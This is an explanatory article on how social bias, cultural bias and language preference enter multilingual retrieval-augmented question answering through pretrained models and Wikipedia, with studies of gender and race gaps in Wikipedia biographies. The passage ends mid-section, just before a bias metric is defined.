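# Bias from pretrained language models and Wikipedia in multilingual search and question answering, and how it is measured

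## How a multilingual question-answering system works and where bias can enter

A multilingual question-answering system answers a question in the language the user asked it in, using documents that may be in any other language. A Japanese speaker who wants to know what an American politician studied at university can get an answer in Japanese, even if only the English Wikipedia records it. Most research systems rely on a pretrained language model and Wikipedia. Developers train the model on large amounts of general text before anyone adapts it to search or question answering. Wikipedia exists in hundreds of languages, and a separate community writes each edition, so the Finnish Wikipedia is not a translation of the English one.

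Wikipedia and pretrained language models are both biased. Wikipedia's volunteers write more about some people and places than about others. *Bias Beyond English* (2025), reviewing earlier work, states that language models keep the biases of their training text and pass them on. A system that combines the two can give skewed answers even if nobody intended it. Whether one finds bias, and how much, depends a good deal on which part of the system one measures.

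### From question to answer

*Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of search across languages, describes a four-stage pipeline. First, query rewriting changes or expands the user's question before the search. For example, it might add the words "gyoza" and "history" to "origin of dumplings". A retriever then finds candidate passages in the document collection, and a reranker, a second and slower model, reorders them. Finally, a generator, which is a language model, writes the answer from the question and the top passages. The whole pipeline is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

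The pipeline is still standard. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives sample code that rewrites the question, fetches 200 candidate passages, reranks them and passes the top eight to the generator. A passage ranked ninth cannot affect the answer, so small differences in ranking can matter.

CORA is an older system but a useful example. *One Question Answering Model for Many Languages with Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval* (Asai, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presented it as the first single model that could take questions in many languages and search in many languages. It has only a retriever and a generator, with no separate reranker. It also has no query rewriter, so the question goes into the search as the user typed it.

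One of their examples is a question in Japanese about what Ron Paul, the former US congressman, majored in as an undergraduate. The retriever first turns it into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. One can think of the list as a position on a map with 768 directions instead of two, where training has placed texts that belong together near each other, ideally whatever their language. Every passage in the collection has such a list too. To compare the question q with a passage p, the system multiplies the first number of one list by the first number of the other, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the results. The sum is the inner product, and it serves as the relevance score:

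s(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

If each list had only three numbers, a question with the list (2, 1, 0) would score 7 against a passage with (3, 1, 1) and 2 against a passage with (0, 2, 3), so the first passage would rank higher. The system computes the passages' lists in advance and stores them, which makes the search fast. Rerankers usually read the question and the passage together, word by word, which Goworek and colleagues describe as more accurate but too slow for more than a short list of candidates.

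The 768 unlabelled numbers can encode patterns from pretraining as well as meaning, even though nothing in the formula refers to gender, nationality or language. A passage might score well because it answers the question, because it is in the same language as the question, or because it has "he" where the training text usually had "he", and the score alone is not enough to tell these reasons apart.

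The model that produces the lists is multilingual BERT (mBERT), a pretrained model which Asai and colleagues trained further for search. They gave it questions, each with a passage that answers it (p⁺) and several that do not (p⁻), and minimised

loss = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻)) ]

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the right passage's score rises above those of the wrong ones. At this stage the retriever learns what counts as relevant only from examples, so the source of those examples affects which passages it retrieves.

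For the Ron Paul question, the generator's input includes a Japanese passage with his date of birth, party and seat in Congress, and an English passage recording that he graduated from Gettysburg College in 1957 with a degree in biology. The generator, another pretrained model called mT5, reads the question and the retrieved passages, each with its rank and article title, and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. A tag after the question specifies the language of the answer, but the answer is sometimes in the wrong language anyway. In a hand check of 50 wrong answers to Japanese questions, 18% were correct except for the language, which was usually English. A matching sample of Spanish errors contained no such cases.

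### The collection and the training examples

CORA searches 43.6 million passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, taken from the February 2019 versions of 13 language editions of Wikipedia. English supplies 18.0 million, or 41%. Spanish has 5.7 million, Japanese 5.1 million, and Russian and Swedish about 4.5 million each. Bengali has 180,000, a hundredth of the English figure and a fifth of the Finnish one, although it has many times more speakers than Finnish. Asai and colleagues left out most editions to keep the index small and the search fast. Chinese is one of the omitted editions, and in a sample of 50 wrong answers to questions in simplified Chinese, 70% were due to retrieval errors, compared with 28% for Japanese.

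The training examples add another skew to the one in the available text. The first batch came from Natural Questions, a set of English queries to Google, and two multilingual datasets, TyDi QA and XOR-TyDi QA. In these datasets, the answering passage is always in English or in the language of the question. A retriever trained only on this batch often returned passages that were in the question's language, or a similar one, but did not help to answer it.

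Asai and colleagues mined Wikipedia to get more varied training examples without paying annotators. Language links connect articles on the same subject in different editions. Suppose the answer to an English question is a person. The link from that person's English article gives the name in Finnish, which becomes the Finnish answer. A second link, from the English article that contained the evidence, leads to the Finnish article on the same subject, and all of its passages become candidates. The retriever's search results are added to the candidates too. The generator then tries to answer the question from each candidate separately. Passages that produce the right answer become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. The retriever then trains again on the enlarged set.

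Mining raised the average F1 score on development questions from XOR-TyDi QA from 27.9 to 31.4. F1 measures the overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

But this method only works for answers whose Wikipedia articles are linked across languages. Asai and colleagues note that the links cannot translate an answer that is not an entity, such as a short phrase. The design also has a consequence they do not measure. If a chemist has an English biography but no Telugu one, a question with her name as the answer yields no Telugu training example by this route. The same is true of a festival or a village. If the biographies missing from an edition are disproportionately those of women or minorities, the retriever gets fewer training examples for finding these people. Determining whether this imbalance exists requires evidence about Wikipedia itself.

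The labelling step assumes that a passage lacks the evidence if the generator fails to produce the correct answer from it. This is reasonable for removing passages that mention the answer by accident, but less reliable for languages the generator handles poorly. A good passage in one of those languages can be labelled as a bad one, which trains the next retriever to rank it lower.

### Which languages the answers come from

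Asai and colleagues took a sample of questions from MKQA, a test set of 10,000 English questions translated into other languages, and counted the languages of the passages that the retriever returned. Most were in the language of the question, in English, or in a related language. The share in the question's own language was 99.4% for Thai, 64.0% for Russian, and only 18.9% for Korean. Where the collection had no passages in the user's language, the retriever drew on neighbouring languages. Portuguese questions got 22.8% of their passages from Spanish, and Khmer questions got 58.1% from Thai and 34.0% from English.

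They then let the system search only the English passages.

| Test questions | F1, all 13 editions | F1, English only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR-TyDi QA, average | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Arabic | 42.6 | 20.5 |
| Japanese | 33.4 | 23.2 |
| Telugu | 26.1 | 11.5 |
| MKQA, average | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Thai | 6.3 | 8.3 |

On XOR-TyDi QA the loss is large, and for Telugu and Arabic more than half the score goes. On MKQA it is slight, and Thai even improves. The likeliest reason is who asked the questions. Native speakers of the seven languages wrote the ones in XOR-TyDi QA, about things they wanted to know, and annotators took many of the answers from the Wikipedia in that language. The questions in MKQA are what English speakers typed into Google, and for those the English Wikipedia mostly suffices. A developer who tested only on MKQA would conclude that the other editions hardly matter. (The MKQA figures here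 also come from just 350 questions per language, so small differences deserve little weight.)

### Where later systems rewrite the question

Since CORA, many systems have added a step that changes the user's question before the search. The simplest such step is to translate the question into English. According to *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025), this loses information when the relevant documents exist only in the original language. Other systems, such as the one in *Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation* (2026), break a complicated question into smaller ones.

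*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DELTA, a more elaborate system built for questions in eight languages. One language model translates the question into English, and another supplies article titles in both languages, alternative names and a hint about the region. DELTA joins these to the original question in a single query. If the model's confidence that the question belongs to a particular culture is high, DELTA repeats the original wording up to three times to give it more weight. Unlike CORA, DELTA also has a reranker, which cuts 50 candidates to five.

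*Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes LcRL, in which the answering model writes its own search queries, over several turns if necessary. The first search covers the Wikipedia edition in the user's language, the second covers all the other editions, and any further search covers the English edition.

Each of these designs adds a pretrained model at the start of the pipeline, which can introduce bias because the model's interpretation of the query shapes all the input to the retriever. The effect of such rewriting on search has to be tested empirically, and Goworek and colleagues describe research on multilingual query expansion as limited.

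### Three things that go by the name of bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, for example by gender, race or religion. For example, in *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested the model Llama 3 8B on English sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, where the grammar determines which person the pronoun refers to. The model gave the correct person a higher probability 94% of the time when the pronoun matched the stereotype of that person's occupation, and 67% of the time when it went against the stereotype.

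Cultural bias is a tilt towards the people, places, facts or viewpoints of some cultures over others. For example, a version of CORA that searches only English passages serves English speakers' questions much better than Telugu speakers' questions. Cultural bias can also enter the tools for studying bias. Park and colleagues had a model assign each question to the language of the place or culture it concerns, and instructed it to use English only for English-speaking topics and "genuinely global" ones, which makes English the default for topics not tied to a particular culture.

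Language preference is a system's tendency to favour documents in some languages for reasons other than their relevance. For example, a retriever might rank an English passage above a Korean one that answers the question equally well. A count of retrieved languages, like the one for CORA, does not establish a preference, because the passages may have been retrieved for their relevance. Asai and colleagues asked a Spanish speaker to check 25 Norwegian questions for which CORA had returned Spanish passages, and in 96% of cases the passages helped to answer the question.

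The three are easy to confuse. Suppose a question in Telugu about a Telugu novelist returns only English passages. The retriever may be favouring English, or the Telugu Wikipedia may have no article on the novelist. Retraining the retriever would help only in the first case. Whether the system treats women novelists differently from men is a separate question.

### Where to measure

Bias can appear in a corpus, a model or a system's output. Researchers can look for it in a corpus without running any model, for example by counting how many of an encyclopedia's biographies are about women. They can also examine a pretrained model for the associations it has learned, or check which passages a finished system ranks first and what answers it gives.

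Researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic measures of bias in models and systems. Intrinsic measures are computed inside a model, from its embeddings or the probabilities it assigns to words, while extrinsic measures are computed from what the system does in use. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) describes the trade-off between them. Extrinsic scores measure behavior that affects users directly, but they cover all the components together and don't show which one is responsible. Intrinsic scores isolate the language model, which users never use by itself.

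If intrinsic and extrinsic bias scores were correlated, one could test mBERT once and predict how every system built on it would behave. In an early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable relation. They urged researchers to focus on extrinsic measures, but *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) found that the literature still dealt largely with intrinsic ones.

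Sivakumar and colleagues have since found a connection. They suspected that earlier studies had missed it partly because those studies measured bias differently inside the model and outside it. They therefore used the same measure for both, which was how much more often a model picks a given occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. They compared each model's bias before and after prompting, which here means giving the model instructions, with or without worked examples, and leaving its weights unchanged. In four models, the patterns of bias across 40 occupations before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more. On question answering, the correlation was highest for socioeconomic status (at least 0.99) and lowest for nationality (at least 0.42), with religion in between (at least 0.69).

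This correlation is strong evidence that bias persists, but it measures the pattern of bias and not its size. In Llama 3 70B, prompting reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the same occupations still leaned the same way. The result also applies to models that take prompts, whereas much of the older work studied models like BERT that researchers had retrained for a task. CORA's retriever is of the older type and DELTA's generator is of the newer type, so each finding may well apply to a different component of a current pipeline. Neither finding comes from a search system, so neither is a reliable guide to how a retriever behaves.

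### Measuring bias and warning of it

In a short statement on CORA's societal impact, Asai and colleagues discuss wrong answers and misinformation on Wikipedia. They reasonably argue that an open system makes both easier to examine than one that relies on commercial translation and search services. The statement does not cover social bias, which they did not measure.

Newer systems have changed little in this respect. Park and colleagues measure language preference in detail, and their ethics statement warns of uneven coverage and poorer answers for under-resourced communities, but they report no comparison by gender, race or religion. Qi and colleagues state that their work does "not involve or affect attributes related to gender, sex, or race". This is hard to believe of a system that uses Wikipedia to answer questions about people, and they do not test it. *Steering beyond Language* (2026),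 which improves multilingual embeddings of the sort that retrievers use, warns that the embeddings may retain societal biases and that better matching across languages does not guarantee fairness, but it leaves the checking to users.

Most measurements of bias come from separate audits, and few of these examine finished systems. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 studies of bias in multilingual and non-English models published up to the end of 2024. Only eight measured bias by comparing how well a model performed a task for different groups. Ninety-two covered sexism, and the tests were concentrated in Indo-European and well-resourced languages. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) examines gender and racial bias in three multilingual models across ten languages, but these models match images with text rather than answer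 questions.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) comes closest to a direct test, measuring stereotyped answers from RAG systems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers machine-translated their English documents for the Japanese and Chinese tests because neither language had suitable collections of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped text.

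## How Wikipedia biographies treat women and minorities

Social bias in Wikipedia is easiest to count in biographies, because each article is about one person. Bias can lie in who has an article, in how the articles link to one another, and in how they describe people. These are worth measuring separately, because editors could write very few articles about women yet describe them just as they would men, or cover both equally but dwell on the women's husbands. They also affect question-answering systems differently. If a person has no article, the system may have no passage to retrieve, whereas slanted wording in an article becomes part of the text that the generator reads.

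### Who has an article

*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) counted biographies in the 20 largest language editions of Wikipedia, using data from 2014. Women were the subjects of 15.5% of biographies in the English edition, 13.2% in the German, which had the lowest share, and 22.6% in the Korean, which had the highest. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (Klein and Konieczny, 2015) used Wikidata, a database of facts shared by all the editions. Of the 2.3 million people with a recorded gender, 15.6% were women.

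The share has risen since. WikiProject Women in Red, whose volunteers have been writing missing biographies of women since 2015, puts it at 20.38% of 2.1 million English biographies in June 2026. Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Women Shape Wikipedia. Join Women’s Month on Wikipedia 2026* (2026) gives 18.4% for the Czech edition. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, estimates 19% overall, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026).

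| Edition | Women's share, 2014 | Women's share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Czech | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| All editions together | 15.6% | about 19% |

The two columns rest on different ways of identifying biographies, so the size of the rise is approximate.

Women make up a larger share of new biographies than of old ones. According to counts from Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, the English edition grew by about 16,000 biographies between 14 March and 20 June 2026, and women accounted for roughly 29% of the increase. Because the edition already had two million biographies, this raised women's overall share by only 0.06 percentage points.

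Some published figures group people by the language they speak or write, not by the Wikipedia edition that covers them. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026), for example, women are 18.1% of the people who speak or write German and 29.7% of those who speak or write English. The same study found that Wikidata had an English name for every person in it, a Hindi name for 18.2% and a Swahili name for 5.1%. A system that relies on Wikidata to translate names would therefore lack Hindi and Swahili names for most of these people.

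The share of biographies that should be about women is disputed. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, argues that it should be less than half, because women have historically had fewer chances to become notable. Koren used lists of the most important topics to cover, which Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 topics, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. Extending this trend to the two million biographies in English gives about 25%. Koren calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific", and any bias in whom the editors consider important also affects the estimate, since they wrote the lists. The share of women in the English edition is below even this lenient benchmark.

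Women may also have to be better known than men to get an article. If so, women with articles should be more famous on average than men with articles, and the shortage of women should be worst among minor figures. Wagner and colleagues measured fame by the number of language editions with an article on the person. Among people born since 1900 who appeared in only one edition, there were 5.62 men for every woman. If gender made no difference, there would have been 4.94.

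They also fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

log(expected number of editions) = a + 0.119 × female + profession + decade of birth

where "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, a woman's biography appeared in 13% more editions than that of a man with the same profession and decade of birth. For people born before 1900 the coefficient was slightly negative (−0.044), so the pattern holds only for the modern group. Google searches for a sample of 5,245 people pointed the same way. Women drew noticeable search interest in 1.93 regions on average and men in 1.51, though the median was zero for both, and this comparison did not adjust for age or profession.

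Wagner and colleagues call the result a subtle glass ceiling, but some recent evidence points the other way. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar (2026), who checked whether 5,825 biology professors at leading US research universities had Wikipedia biographies. Women were less likely than men to have one until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men who had them, which suggests that men had to meet a higher standard. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. A second study in the same review surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany. In science and engineering, women were more likely than men to have an article in the German edition, and in other fields gender made no difference.

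Professors are a small group that editing campaigns target, so these findings don't rule out a large overall gap. But they make it hard to believe that all women face the same higher threshold.

### How articles link to one another

Search engines often use links to judge how important a page is. The best-known method, PageRank, gives an article a high score if many other high-scoring articles link to it. Wagner and colleagues applied it to a network of about 700,000 English biographies and 4.2 million links. Among people born since 1900, 10.5% of the links from men's articles to other biographies led to women, compared with about 17% in a random network. Of the links from women's articles, 45.1% led to women. Most articles are about men, so women are at a disadvantage overall. Women made up 16.8% of people born since 1900 but a smaller share of the top-ranked biographies, at every list length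 the researchers checked.

The evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that editors favour men when adding links. They compared the real network of links with random networks that kept features such as the number of links per article, but not people's occupations. A footballer's article links to team-mates and managers, who are mostly of the same sex, so some of the pattern would appear even if every editor were impartial.

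CORA ranks passages by comparing their text with the question, so missing links would not directly lower the score of a passage about a woman. They are more likely to affect a system that gets its passages from a web search engine.

### How articles describe people

To find the words most typical of each gender, Wagner and colleagues took the opening sections of English biographies and computed pointwise mutual information (PMI):

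PMI(gender, word) = log [ P(gender, word) / (P(gender) × P(word)) ]

PMI is zero when a word is equally common for both genders. If "husband" appeared in 6% of women's introductions and 2% of all introductions, the ratio in the brackets would be 3, and the PMI would be log 3. Of the 200 words and two-word phrases most typical of women born before 1900, 15% were about family, relationships or gender, compared with 2% for men. For people born since 1900, the figures were 9.5% and 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

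Wagner and colleagues also looked for a subtler effect. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe the successes of their own group in general terms and those of outsiders in specific ones, and to do the reverse for failures. For example, "he is a bad actor" is general, while "he failed in this play" is specific. As a rough measure of generality, the study used the share of adjectives among positive and negative words. Adjectives made up 28.0% of the positive words about men and 25.5% of those about women, compared with 13.5% and 13.7% of the negative words. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the second is close to zero.

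Men and women on Wikipedia do different jobs, which complicates all such comparisons. The three words most typical of men born since 1900 were "played", "league" and "football". Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022), in *Wikigender*, partly corrected for this by using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. They then trained a simple model to guess a person's gender from the adjectives in the introduction. It was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Including nouns raised accuracy to 62.9%. "Beautiful" and "romantic" were associated with women, and "offensive" and "defensive" with men, although the words associated with men look more like sports terms than judgements of character. Wording therefore differs by gender within occupations, but the difference in adjectives alone is slight.

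### Matching each article with a comparable one

Wikipedia articles about men mention football more because there are more male footballers, in life and on Wikipedia, not because editors leave out women's football careers. A raw comparison of men's and women's articles is therefore partly a comparison of athletes with everyone else. To account for this, Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, paired each article with one about a similar person.

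One study started with 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people, collected in March 2020, leaving out stubs and very short articles. Its program matches each woman with the most similar man, so an American actress might be matched with an American actor. Similarity is based on the categories that editors assign to each article, such as "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc." for Steve Jobs.

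Simply counting shared categories works badly. Sharing "Living people" means nothing here, while sharing "American short story writers" means a good deal, so the program gives rare categories more weight. Articles with many categories would also win too often, but dividing by the number of categories overcorrects and favours articles with few. Field and colleagues divide by a compromise instead:

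(1 − slope) × pivot + slope × n

Here n is the number of categories in the candidate article, the pivot is the average number of categories (9.3), and the slope, which they tuned to 0.3, sets how much n affects the divisor. The divisor is 9.5 for an article with 10 categories and 15.5 for one with 30, so tripling the categories raises it by only 63%. The program then discards any pair with fewer than two categories in common.

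They tested the method on groups that should not differ from their matches, such as random sets of articles or players of American football from Pennsylvania. It did best overall of the six matching methods they tried.

Matching changed the results substantially. "Himself" and "wife" replaced "Season", "League" and "club" among the words most typical of articles about men. Articles about Asian Americans were longer than those in the comparison group before matching (738 words against 711) but shorter after it (792 against 854). Articles about African Americans appeared 191 words longer before matching, but that difference disappeared afterward.

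| Group | Pairs | Words: group / matches | Language editions: group / matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 64,828 | 669 / 792 | 5.4 / 6.1 |
| African Americans | 8,404 | 943 / 959 | 6.2 / 6.8 |
| Asian Americans | 3,473 | 792 / 854 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| Hispanic Americans | 3,813 | 1,017 / 1,027 | 7.5 / 7.6 |
| Non-binary people | 127 | 1,087 / 915 | 7.8 / 5.9 |
| Transgender women | 134 | 1,115 / 837 | 8.3 / 5.5 |

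Cisgender women are women who are not transgender. The matches for the three gender groups are cisgender men, and those for the ethnic groups are other Americans. The differences in length are statistically significant only for cisgender women and Asian Americans, and those in the number of editions are significant for every group in the table except Hispanic Americans.

Articles about women were 16% shorter than those about comparable men. They were also about a year and a half newer, and having had less time to grow may explain part of the gap. Klein and Konieczny had found women's articles to be roughly 10% shorter across the large editions, without matching them to articles about comparable men, although several other early studies found women's articles to be longer.

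The edition counts conflict with the glass ceiling argument. Wagner and colleagues found women in more editions than men of the same profession, while Field and colleagues found them in fewer. I would trust the second result more for living people, because Field and colleagues matched people much more closely than by broad profession. Wagner and colleagues also covered the dead. Edition counts are ambiguous, since a high count can suggest that a group faces a higher bar and a low count can suggest neglect.

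Women with an English biography had fewer links to other language editions than comparable men. This matters more directly for CORA, because mining those links would tend to produce fewer training examples with women as the answer, though nobody appears to have counted these examples.

The gaps also vary by language. Biographies of African Americans were more likely than their matches to exist in Haitian, Yoruba, Swahili, Punjabi and the constructed language Ido, and less likely to exist in 47 other languages. Biographies of Asian Americans were more likely to exist in Hindi, Chinese, Tagalog and three other Asian languages, and less likely in 42 others. Editors seem to favour people connected to their own readers. This is reasonable in any one edition, but it leaves gaps across dozens of languages, and adding a few articles in one language would not close them.

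Comparing article lengths across language editions gives better evidence of a gap that editors could fix. In the 912 pairs where both people had a Spanish article, the articles about African Americans averaged 660 words and those about their matches averaged 824. The English articles about the same people did not differ significantly in length (1,639 and 1,544 words), so a shortage of material is unlikely to explain the Spanish gap. The result for Chinese is similar, but it is based on 240 pairs and is barely statistically significant.

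Looking at race or gender alone can also hide differences. African American women had articles in 1.29 fewer editions than comparable American women whose articles had no racial label, but in 0.48 more than comparable men whose articles had none.

The most striking difference for non-binary people and transgender women was in content. The "Personal Life" section took up 8.5% of the articles about non-binary people, compared with 2.7% of the matched articles, and 7.3% of the articles about transgender women, compared with 1.9%. These sections often focus on gender identity, which editors rarely treat as noteworthy in anyone else.

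### What the group labels leave out

Field and colleagues wanted to know how editors and readers perceive a person, so they took their labels from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They took gender mostly from Wikidata, and used the pronouns in the article for 38,955 people without an entry. When both sources were available, they agreed 98% of the time.

Race was harder to identify because editors rarely label anyone as white. The program looked for categories such as "American academics of Mexican descent". Barack Obama is listed among the "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush is listed among the "Governors of Texas". The comparison group therefore consists of Americans with no racial label, about 90% of whom were white by the researchers' estimate. When the researchers checked their African American labels against the ethnicity recorded in Wikidata, 98.5% of the labels were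 correct, but they covered only 69% of the people Wikidata recorded as African American. The researchers excluded football and basketball players from the comparison group because editors often leave their race unmarked.

The racial categories come from the US census and apply only to Americans, so they cannot be used to study, for example, how the French edition treats French minorities. Matching also excluded about 40% of the women's articles from the final comparison. The method compares only existing articles, so it cannot detect people whom editors never wrote about.

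### Does Wikipedia add bias or reflect it?

How to close the gap depends on its cause, which is disputed. Better editing can correct bias that editors introduce, but it cannot make up for a lack of newspaper coverage.

The argument that Wikipedia reflects the world starts with its rules. Editors may write only about people whom independent sources have covered, and those sources are skewed. *The media still quote men more often than women* (Hochstrasser, 2026) reports an Australian study that found men over-represented as sources even in fields where women do most of the work, such as health, where women are 75% of the workforce. Wagner and colleagues also note their earlier finding that men and women on three outside lists of notable people were equally likely to have an article, which is reassuring only if the lists themselves are fair.

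Klein and Konieczny ranked countries by their Wikipedia Gender Index (WIGI), which is women's share of the biographies of people from a given country born in a given period. They compared this ranking with those from four established measures of gender equality, which draw on things like income, education and seats in parliament. The rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GroupLens' *Presenting the Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, which covers a later version of the index, reports that such correlations grew stronger over time, and that the index also tracks US labour statistics after adjusting for occupation.

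Correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 leave a lot unexplained, and a high share of women on Wikipedia can coexist with a good deal of inequality. South Korea ranked second on WIGI but 117th on the World Economic Forum's gender gap index, and Bahrain ranked fourth on WIGI but 124th on the Forum's index. Klein and Konieczny suspected that some editions have many biographies of women because they cover many celebrities. In the seven editions they tested, women were more likely than men to be actors, singers, athletes or models.

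Critics point to who edits Wikipedia. *Visibility layers* cites estimates that between 8.5% and 16.1% of editors are women, and earlier findings that editors write proportionally more about people of their own gender. A review of Wikipedia research, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), concludes that no later study has overturned the finding that most editors are men. This imbalance makes bias likely, but figures on who the editors are don't measure bias in the biographies themselves.

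The shorter Spanish articles and the case of the biology professors, where a volunteer campaign helped reverse a gap within a few years, are stronger evidence. Wagner and colleagues add that editors are responsible for differences in language because they must write in their own words. This argument is less convincing, since an editor can rephrase a newspaper profile and still repeat its emphasis on a woman's marriage.

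The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article before she won the Nobel Prize in 2018. Critics of Wikipedia point out that editors repeatedly rejected drafts about her. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, attribute her absence to a lack of material about her on the web. Both may be right, because a lack of sources is the usual reason editors reject a draft.

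Women's share of biographies probably falls short of 50% mostly because of history and the sources, while editors have more to do with the differences in article length and language coverage between comparable people. A retriever that searches Wikipedia inherits the gap whatever its cause.

### When there is less evidence to retrieve

Fan and Gardent built a system that writes English Wikipedia biographies, which gives an idea of how a lack of source material affects generated text. The system receives a person's name and occupation and searches the web, excluding Wikipedia. A retriever selects about 40 relevant sentences by inner product, much as CORA does with passages. The pretrained model BART then writes one section from them and chooses the next section's heading, and the process repeats.

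They tested it on a general sample of biographies and on 1,527 biographies of women, including separate sets for women in science, in Asia and in Africa. The web pages that the search found shared 39.8% of their words with the real Wikipedia article for the general sample, but only 24.9% for the women. The generated writing was also better for the general sample. The table gives ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the generated text and the real article by the longest sequence of words they share. The simpler system reads the first thousand or so words of the search results instead of selecting sentences.

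| Test set | Simpler system | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Women | 17.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Women in science | 18.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| Women in Asia | 16.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| Women in Africa | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

Better retrieval helped every group, but it helped the general sample most. The gap between the general sample and women in Africa grew from 2.6 points to 4.5. This may be because there is less good evidence to find about the other groups.

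The experiment does not isolate gender. The general sample includes women as well as men, and Fan and Gardent did not match the two sets by occupation, so the footballer problem applies here too. They also chose the women partly from lists of famous women and from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated as good. The real articles about the women were also shorter, averaging 766 words against 892. BART is weak by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a newer model would write, though it would have the same shortage of sources.

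Much of the system's text was unsupported, even when it was fluent. Human judges examined 100 generated sections and found that 68% of the information was not in the real article. They could confirm only 17% of this added information from the web pages. In a separate check of 250 sentences from real biographies, about half of the information was missing from the web evidence.

Fan and Gardent tried to reduce the gap by training the simpler system further on biographies of women from the other sets. The score for women in Asia rose from 16.7 to 17.3 and for women in Africa from 16.4 to 16.8, while the general sample stayed at about 19. The extra training may have helped the model work with poor evidence, but it could not supply facts that the search had missed.

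## What multilingual pretraining does to a model's biases

Many question-answering systems search Wikipedia for passages, and pretrained models also learn partly from its text. mBERT, the model behind CORA's retriever, was pretrained only on Wikipedia. A model trained on many languages can pick up a bias in one and show it in another. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether this makes multilingual models more biased overall than monolingual ones.

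### How an association moves between languages

mBERT learned by guessing hidden words. During training, the program hides some words in a sentence, the model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more probable. Suppose that "she" fills the gap in "the nurse said ___ was tired" nine times out of ten. A model that gives "she" a probability of 90% will guess better than one that gives "he" and "she" 50% each. Training rewards the stereotype for the same reason that it rewards linking Paris with France. Models that write text learn by guessing the next word, with much the same effect.

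A multilingual model uses one set of weights for all its languages, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. This lets a system trained on English questions handle Finnish ones. But if the English word "nurse" lies close to "she" and "woman", a Finnish word that training has moved close to "nurse" may lie close to them too, even though Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

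Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that systems trained in one language and used in another carry gender bias from the first to the second. The amount of bias depended partly on an engineering choice, which language the researchers aligned the others to.

Sharing a model between languages can also reduce bias. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) compares multilingual models with monolingual ones. The multilingual models had more gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese but less in Spanish and German, where grammar marks gender more heavily. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but they had not expected racial bias to transfer, because racial categories differ so much between cultures. Prejudice in Japanese against Okinawans, for example, is unlikely to come from English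 text.

### Five languages compared

Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, tested sentiment analysis models in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. These models classify text as positive or negative. A fair model should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

Levy and colleagues adapted 63 English templates, such as "Everyone hates {group} {male/female}", which can become "Everyone hates Jewish women" or "Everyone hates Hispanic men". The templates produced 270 sentences about race, 684 about religion, 1,224 about nationality and 54 about gender alone. Human translators translated the sentences into the other four languages, and other native speakers checked the results. The researchers wrote separate male and female versions because Spanish, Italian and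 Hebrew grammar would otherwise have forced the translators to choose a gender.

Their main measure is the multi-group comparison metric (MCM):

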